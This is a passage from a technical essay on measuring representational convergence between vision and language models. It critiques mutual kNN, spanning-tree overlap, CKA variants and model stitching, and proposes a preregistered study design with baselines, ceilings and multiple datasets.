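In the five-input example from the start, X = (0, 1, 10, 11, 100) and Y = (0, 10, 1, 11, 100). The tree for X connects inputs 1–2, 3–4, 2–3 and 4–5, and the tree for Y connects 1–3, 2–4, 2–3 and 4–5. Two of the four edges match, so the overlap is 0.5, slightly above the chance level of 0.4. Mutual kNN at k = 1 was 0.2, slightly below its chance level.

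You et al. compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, using calibrated layer maxima. All 204 model pairs shared significantly more tree edges than expected by chance. Tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as mutual kNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the model pairs. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

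### How global is a spanning tree?

Shi and colleagues point out that every minimum spanning tree contains the edge from each input to its nearest neighbour. An input is still unconnected when the construction reaches its shortest edge, so the construction always adds that edge. Two inputs share an edge if they are each other's nearest neighbour, but even if all inputs were paired this way, these edges would make up at least half of the tree. The remaining edges are bridges between groups. In the five-input example, 4–5 is a nearest-neighbour edge in both trees, and 2–3 is a bridge in both.

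In 136 pairs of models compared on 2,047 Wikipedia pairs, the median share of shared tree edges that were nearest-neighbour edges was 87.5% halfway through the models and 88.9% at the last layer. Tree overlap was only 1.20 and 1.32 times the overlap of single nearest neighbours, respectively. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats a local measure, so the correlation of 0.968 is not independent confirmation.

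But nearest-neighbour edges also made up 84% to 85% of each model's whole tree, so they were only slightly over-represented among the shared edges. The bridges still overlapped more than expected by chance in 93% of model pairs halfway through the models and in all pairs at the last layer. It is unclear whether this overlap grows with model size. At the last layer, the size trend for BLOOMZ was 0.57, with a corrected p-value of 0.23. The bridges are therefore better evidence that models are globally similar than that they converge globally as they get larger.

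### How closely do the distances match?

To bring in distances, You and colleagues first divided all distances in each model by their 90th percentile. They then gave each shared neighbour or tree edge a weight that depends on its length in the two models:

weight = (shorter length / longer length)^(1/τ)

The tolerance τ controls how much a mismatch matters. With a very large τ, every shared edge counts fully and the score equals the original. The last two columns give the average calibrated score as a percentage of the score without weights.

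| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Weight if lengths differ by 1% | Mutual kNN kept | Tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.37 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A smaller tolerance τ lowers every score that isn't based on identical distances, so lower scores alone aren't surprising. The change in the link between alignment and model size is more informative. You et al. found that stricter tolerances significantly weakened this link, both for neighbours and for trees. They found a similar pattern with distances that follow an estimate of the data's local shape, and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

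The percentages also give a rough idea of how large the mismatches are. If the logarithm of the ratio between two lengths had an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.17, mutual kNN would keep about 85%, 37% and 6% of its score, close to the observed values. The distances to shared neighbours would then typically differ by somewhat less than 20%. A difference this small may not show much agreement, because distances in high-dimensional representations often fall within a narrow range, so two unrelated distances might differ by little more.

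Local and global scores clearly separated only at the two strictest tolerances. At τ = 0.001, all 204 model pairs still scored significantly above chance for neighbours, compared with 85.3% for trees. At τ = 0.0001, the figures were 89.7% for neighbours and 40.2% for trees, but lengths have to match to about one part in 10,000 to count for much at that setting, which is hardly a reasonable requirement for two different models. The neighbour score is also based on 10,240 relations, compared with only 1,023 for the tree score, so it has more chances to include a few near-exact matches.

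Two models could still have all distances in the same order and differ only in how those distances are scaled. Shi and colleagues tested this by predicting one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that never decreases. The curve explained only a further 0.04% of the discrepancy halfway through the models and 0.12% at the last layer. Vision and language models therefore differ in which inputs they place further apart, and rescaling the distances would not remove this difference.

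### Categories, fine neighbourhoods or distances?

Agreement on nearest neighbours best supports the claim that vision and language models learn similar categories. The models agree on broad neighbourhoods in pools of a thousand and of a million items, and stronger language models agree more with vision models. This finding is real, and neither kind of model was trained on the other's kind of data, but the categories may be similar partly because the text and images come from the same internet.

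The evidence for shared fine neighbourhoods is much weaker. The 11% agreement on ImageNet and the slow decline on COCO suggest some overlap, but most of the closest neighbours differ, and there is no good evidence that the overlap grows with language ability. Two vision models, or two language models, agree far more at the same scale than a vision model and a language model do.

Whether models agree on distances depends on which distances a measure emphasises. In the revision's ImageNet tests, CKA between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of its level between vision models, while the rank correlation between the two models' tables of distances reached only 51% to 58% of its level. When the researchers kept just the three largest principal components of each representation, this correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. Those three components account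 for about 80% of the weight in CKA, so a high CKA here is mostly further evidence of shared coarse structure. Within single classes, the rank correlation reached 77% to 85% of its level between vision models, so the disagreement is not simply about details within a class. The models share a rough layout of the data, but there is little support for the claim that they are converging on the same distances.

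## What should a claim of convergence have to show?

Vision and language models can share a rough layout of the data and still disagree about which inputs are closest neighbours, so whether they are converging depends on which kind of similarity is meant. Anyone making a claim of convergence that is meant to hold under different measures has to specify the kind of similarity. They also have to rule out other factors known to affect the scores, such as chance agreement, shared inputs, a few extreme images and the search over layers. These checks take little computation compared with training the networks, but even careful studies have left some of them out.

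### Name the relation first

The choice of measure should follow from the relation in the claim. Each measure leaves something open even when its score is perfect:

| Claim | Measure | What a perfect score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The networks can produce the same patterns across inputs | Mean CCA, with far more inputs than neurons | How strongly each network uses each pattern |
| They put the same inputs close together | Mutual kNN | Where whole clusters lie, and the order of the k neighbours |
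| From each input, the others have the same order of distance | Triplet index | How spread out one cluster is compared with another |
| All distances match up to a common scale | Linear CKA or Procrustes distance | Nothing about distances, though a score just short of perfect can hide a lot |

The triplet index, from *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, is the share of input triplets (A, B, C) for which A is closer to B than to C in both representations or in neither. A companion measure, the quadruplet index, compares the distance between A and B with the distance between C and D. Ignoring ties, unrelated representations score about one half on either index, regardless of their width or the number of inputs.

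In the five-input example from the start, X and Y give the same answer for 21 of the 30 comparisons, so the triplet index is 0.70. Linear CKA was 0.98 and mutual kNN was 0.2. A researcher could therefore use the same ten numbers to report near-identity with CKA, moderate agreement with the triplet index, or less agreement than chance with mutual kNN.

The same paper constructs a case in which mutual kNN misses a change in overall layout. The inputs form three tight, well-separated clusters, with the third cluster near the first in one representation and near the second in the other. Mutual kNN is still 1 as long as k is smaller than the cluster size. Here it would support a claim about categories, but not a claim about a shared map of the world.

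A simple way to check that a similarity measure fits a claim is to compare one of the study's own representations with altered copies of it. The score should stay the same after changes that are compatible with the claim, such as a rotation, and fall after changes that are not, such as shuffling inputs within a class.

### State which formula

CKA has many versions besides the ordinary and debiased ones. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, collected CKA code from five research repositories. They needed 12 names so that implementations with the same name all gave the same score. The versions differ in the kernel, in the estimator, and in whether the code converts the result into an angle.

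They ran these versions on 100 pairs of synthetic datasets, each consisting of random data and a copy with added noise. Scores for the same pair could vary widely between versions, and there was no general rule for converting one version's scores into another's.

The datasets had only 40 inputs and 20 features, which probably exaggerates the effect of the estimator. Two unrelated layers with 20 neurons of equal variance would have an ordinary CKA of about 0.33 on 40 inputs and about 0.02 on 1,024. Debiased CKA would average zero in both cases. But using more inputs won't remove differences that come from the kernel.

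Mutual kNN has a similar problem. Many implementations find neighbours by dot product, which makes the score far more sensitive to outliers than Euclidean distance does. Huh and colleagues avoided this particular problem by scaling every representation to unit length, so that dot products rank neighbours exactly as Euclidean distances do.

A claim of convergence should also describe the preprocessing. *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether each representation is first scaled to the same overall size. For one graph network, the correlation between representational similarity and similarity of predictions was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without. For BERT, the unscaled version was much better at separating models trained on correct labels from those trained on randomised labels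 (0.86 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect separation).

A paper should report the kernel, estimator, distance function, k, centering, clipping, scaling, treatment of tokens and code version. Releasing the activations is better still, because other researchers can then apply measures the original team didn't think of.

### Give the score a floor and a ceiling

A claim of convergence has to show a higher similarity score than shuffled inputs produce. Each shuffle has to go through every step that produced the reported score, including any search over layers. To test whether similarity rises with network size, researchers also need the shuffled score at the particular layers they compare, because a threshold from other layers can hide a real rise. Untrained networks of every size provide a second baseline, for detecting similarity that comes from the inputs.

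A claim of convergence also needs a ceiling, which is the most agreement that is realistic under the same settings. Comparing models with the same design, or at least the same medium, gives an estimate of it. If two language models that differ only in seed shared just 20% of their neighbours, an overlap of 0.16 between a vision model and a language model would be close to the most anyone could expect, even though it sounds low.

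A trend needs a ceiling at every size. In a made-up example, the overlap with a vision model rises from 0.18 for a small language model to 0.27 for a large one, and chance is 0.01. Meanwhile, the overlap between two seeds of the same language model rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The share of the way from chance to the ceiling is

small model: (0.18 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01) ≈ 0.35

large model: (0.27 − 0.01) / (0.75 − 0.01) ≈ 0.35

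The larger language model is more reproducible, and this alone could explain its closer match to the vision model. The rise in overlap is real, but it's weak evidence that language models are moving towards vision models in particular. (This ratio is only a rough guide, because nothing guarantees that overlap scales in proportion to reproducibility.)

### Vary what the claim doesn't depend on

Researchers should choose a few layers in advance, such as the middle and last ones, and report the similarity at those layers alongside the maximum across all layers. They should also say which layers gave the maximum. If the maximum rises but similarity at the fixed layers doesn't, or the reverse, the claim should be about the layers where similarity rose rather than about the models as a whole.

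A separate check should test whether a few dominant datapoints are responsible for the score. One can recompute the score without the 1% of inputs that have the largest projections on either network's first component, then without the top 10%, and then with all the inputs but without the first component. The triplet index is a quick test for the same problem. If 2% of the inputs are extreme, about 94% of triplets contain none of them (0.98³ ≈ 0.94), so moving those inputs can change the index by at most about 0.06. When CKA changes a lot but the triplet index barely changes, a few inputs are probably responsible for the CKA score.

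A large change limits the claim to the extreme inputs. It doesn't refute the claim, since the two networks may represent those inputs similarly.

Researchers can vary sample size, k and preprocessing together and report the results in one table. Three sample sizes, three values of k and two kinds of preprocessing give 18 results. It helps to let k grow with the sample in some cells and stay fixed in others, because the two choices test different scales. Clipping has to be one of the preprocessing options, since leaving it out reversed a size trend in BLOOMZ. The researchers should name one cell as the main result before they see any results. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the reported setting was the most sensible one or the most favourable.

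### Use several datasets

Even a perfectly specified similarity score describes two networks on only one set of inputs. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested how far such scores carry over to other datasets. They computed linear CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. For every two datasets, they then correlated the two lists of scores to see whether model pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other.

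The correlation between datasets averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the similarities on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in those on another. The paper's conclusion that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer" between datasets therefore seems too strong for the relative order of the pairs. But the scores themselves varied, and some datasets, particularly medical images and photographs of aircraft, had little in common with most of the others.

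Training objective mattered more than architecture or model size. The relative similarities among models trained without labels carried over best, and those between image classifiers and models trained on image-text pairs carried over worst. The cause is not entirely clear, because objective and training data are confounded in this sample. For instance, only the image-text models had used the largest training sets.

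If good models converge, two models that both do well on a dataset should represent it similarly. This held on datasets restricted to one kind of object, where models with similar representations also had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, this link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. A study that used only one of these datasets could therefore have supported or contradicted the Platonic hypothesis, depending on the dataset.

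Convergence is better tested on different kinds of data than on several datasets of the same kind. A good selection includes everyday photographs, a narrow domain, and inputs unlike the training data, with the trend reported separately for each. Ciernik and colleagues got broadly similar results with linear CKA, RBF CKA and a rank-based comparison of distances, so in this case the choice of inputs may have mattered more than the choice among those measures.

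### Check what the networks do

A similarity score can't tell us whether one network could use another's representation. Model stitching tests this directly. It takes the first layers of network B, adds a simple trainable layer, and feeds the result into the remaining layers of network A. Only the added layer is trained, so A and B stay as they were. The usual score is

stitching penalty = error of the combined network − error of A

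Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at every layer, in architectures ranging from a small convolutional network to a 164-layer ResNet and a vision Transformer. Replacing B with an untrained network gave a high penalty, especially at later layers, so the added layer wasn't simply learning the task itself.

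Stitching and CKA sometimes disagreed sharply. CKA between a ResNet trained with labels and one trained mostly without them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. The stitching result for the 164-layer ResNet also helps to interpret the block structure. Networks of that depth can have very low CKA between seeds because different images dominate their representations, but stitching suggests that the representations are largely compatible.

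Stitching can also show an asymmetry between two networks. When Bansal and colleagues fed the output of a wide network's first layers into a narrower network, the narrower network improved, but the reverse didn't work. A symmetric score such as CKA is the same in both directions, so it can only show that the two networks differ.

A successful stitch is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that they could often stitch small ResNets with high accuracy even when the sending layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer did in the other. They suspect that the layer added to connect the two networks learns to produce inputs that lead the receiving network to the right answer, rather than recreating the representation that network normally receives.

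In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 images in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the class. On normal images, its accuracy was barely above chance. Standard stitching still measured its deep layers as highly similar to those of a normally trained network, because the deep layers of both networks encode the class.

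Their remedy changes the images used to fit the added layer. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sending network represents it almost exactly like the original. They then fit the added layer to match the receiving network's response to this synthetic image. If the two networks ignore different things, the receiving network represents the synthetic image differently from the original, and the fit fails. Under this test, similarity for the network that relied on pixels dropped to chance level, while networks that differed only in seed scored higher.

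This is a useful control, but probably too strict as a general definition. Two networks could respond alike to every natural image and still differ on inputs made from noise. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a true scale of functional similarity to check against, and they tested only image classifiers.

Stitching is most convincing when the result is compared with results from an untrained sending network, from the wrong layer of the trained one, and from a network that solves the task by a shortcut. If the wrong layer works as well as the right one, success is weak evidence that the layers match. Comparing the networks' predictions on ordinary and unfamiliar inputs takes less work and is worth doing first.

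### Do several measures have to agree?

Davari and colleagues recommend using more than one similarity measure, which catches conclusions that depend on a quirk of a single formula. The most cautious rule would go further and accept convergence only if several measures show it, but this would reject some valid claims and accept some invalid ones.

Requiring different measures to agree is too strict because measures of different properties need not agree. Even mutual kNN can be high at one k and low at another, as with the two models that shared only categories. Requiring agreement would mean rejecting a correct description of what the models share. The requirement is also too lenient because some measures fail together. CKA and Procrustes similarity both rise with width for unrelated data, and spanning-tree overlap largely repeats mutual kNN, so a second measure may add little evidence.

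Another option is to use whichever measure best tracks behaviour. Ding and colleagues' benchmark compared three measures this way, and ReSi extends the comparison to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, language and images. Two of its six tests check whether similarity follows differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The others check whether a measure can distinguish models trained with different labels, shortcuts or amounts of data augmentation, and whether similarity falls with the distance between layers.

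No measure ranked first in all three domains. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to mutual kNN, was the best overall for images. These rankings are good evidence against calling any measure the best in general, and they can help someone choose a measure for a specific use.

ReSi is less helpful for settling a claim about convergence, because it doesn't compare vision models with language models, and the measures that do best on each are different. The measures can also be weakly related to behaviour. For a ResNet-18 on a hundred ImageNet classes, the best of the 24 measures had a correlation of only 0.36 with differences in accuracy, and that figure is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 24. Klabunde and colleagues also tested only last-layer representations and did not vary the measures'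 settings.

Two networks can behave alike but have different representations, and anyone who claims convergence is claiming that this hasn't happened. A similarity measure chosen because its scores correlate with similarity in behaviour may miss those cases. If behaviour is all that matters, comparing behaviour directly is simpler.

The remaining option is to tie each claim to one relation, which is the approach behind most of the requirements here. Its weakness is that researchers can choose the relation after seeing the results. They can compare neighbours, distances or directions at several scales, and can usually find some relation on which agreement rises with model size. Huh and colleagues' choice of mutual kNN is open to this objection because they made it after trying CKA. A narrow claim can also be true but not very interesting. Showing that larger models agree more on the nearest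 1% of captions falls far short of showing that they share a model of reality.

Tying a claim of convergence to a specific relation between representations is still the best of the three standards, provided that researchers name the relation before they see the scores and also report the other measures. It is reasonable to require agreement only between measures of the same relation, such as two estimators of CKA. Researchers can then use behavioural tests to check whether the relation affects how the networks behave.

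### A study of one model family

Suppose a team wants to claim that, in one family of language models, larger models' broad neighbourhoods overlap more with those of vision models. It chooses its main measure in advance, which is mutual kNN with Euclidean distance, and applies it to representations from the middle layer of each model, scaled to unit length. It uses 10,000 captioned images per dataset and sets k to 100, so a neighbourhood is the nearest 1%.

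The number of sizes limits how strong the study's evidence can be. If size had no effect, every order of the m sizes would be equally likely, so a perfect rising order would have a one-sided p-value of 1/m!. Allowing one pair to be out of order raises this to 1/(m − 1)!.

| Sizes | Perfect rising order | At most one pair out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 1/24 ≈ 0.042 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
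| 5 | 1/120 ≈ 0.008 | 1/24 ≈ 0.042 |
| 6 | 1/720 ≈ 0.001 | 1/120 ≈ 0.008 |

A trend across three model sizes can never reach the usual 5% significance level, and a trend across four can reach it only if the order is perfect. With five sizes, one pair can be out of order. Comparing each language model with 20 vision models instead of one doesn't change these limits, because the language models are still the same five designs.

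The team would need these networks:

| Networks | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Language models of five sizes, three seeds each, trained on the same text | 15 | The trend, and the ceiling from pairs of seeds |
| Untrained copies of the language models | 15 | Similarity due to the inputs and the design |
| Vision models trained without captions by three methods, two seeds each | 6 | Dependence on the vision model, and a ceiling for vision |
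| Earlier checkpoints of the language models | No extra training | Comparing different sizes at equal skill |

Only 21 of these networks need training. Each dataset gives 90 comparisons between trained language and vision models, but these are far from independent, so the scores for each size should be averaged before the main test. The three seeds show whether the gap between neighbouring sizes is larger than the variation within a size. Runs with different seeds don't count as extra sizes, because they share whatever is peculiar to their design.

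The team would use three datasets, such as everyday photographs, Wikipedia images and aircraft images, and apply the main test to the average across them. It would repeat the analysis for the last layer and for the maximum across layers, redoing the search for that maximum in every shuffle. It would also check the effect of removing dominant inputs and the first component, of clipping, and of changing the sample size and k. Linear CKA, debiased CKA and the triplet index would be secondary measures.

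To check behaviour, the team could fit a linear map from each language model's caption representations to a vision model's image representations, then pass the mapped captions of new images to a classifier trained on the vision model's representations. The map should take the same number of principal components as input for every language model size, say 128, because a wider model would otherwise get a more flexible map. Shuffled captions and untrained language models would serve as controls.

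Before running anything, the team should write down what each possible result would mean:

| Result | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|
| More than one pair of sizes is out of order on the main test | The study doesn't support it |
| Untrained models show the same rise | It fails as a claim about learning |
| The overlap rises no faster than the ceiling | Larger models may only be more reproducible |
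| Models of different sizes score the same at equal skill | Skill explains the trend better than size does |
| The trend reverses without clipping or without the top 1% of inputs | It holds only for that preprocessing or depends on those inputs |
| The trend appears on one dataset only | It becomes a claim about that dataset |
| Mapped captions are no easier to classify at larger sizes | The extra agreement may be real but has no demonstrated use |
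| Mutual kNN rises but CKA doesn't | It stands, but a claim about distances gets no support |

The first two results would refute the claim. Most of the others would narrow it, and a narrower claim could still be worth publishing. Even if everything went well, the finding would cover only one family, whose models share their training text and most of their design. Testing a second family would probably strengthen the general claim more than testing a sixth size would.
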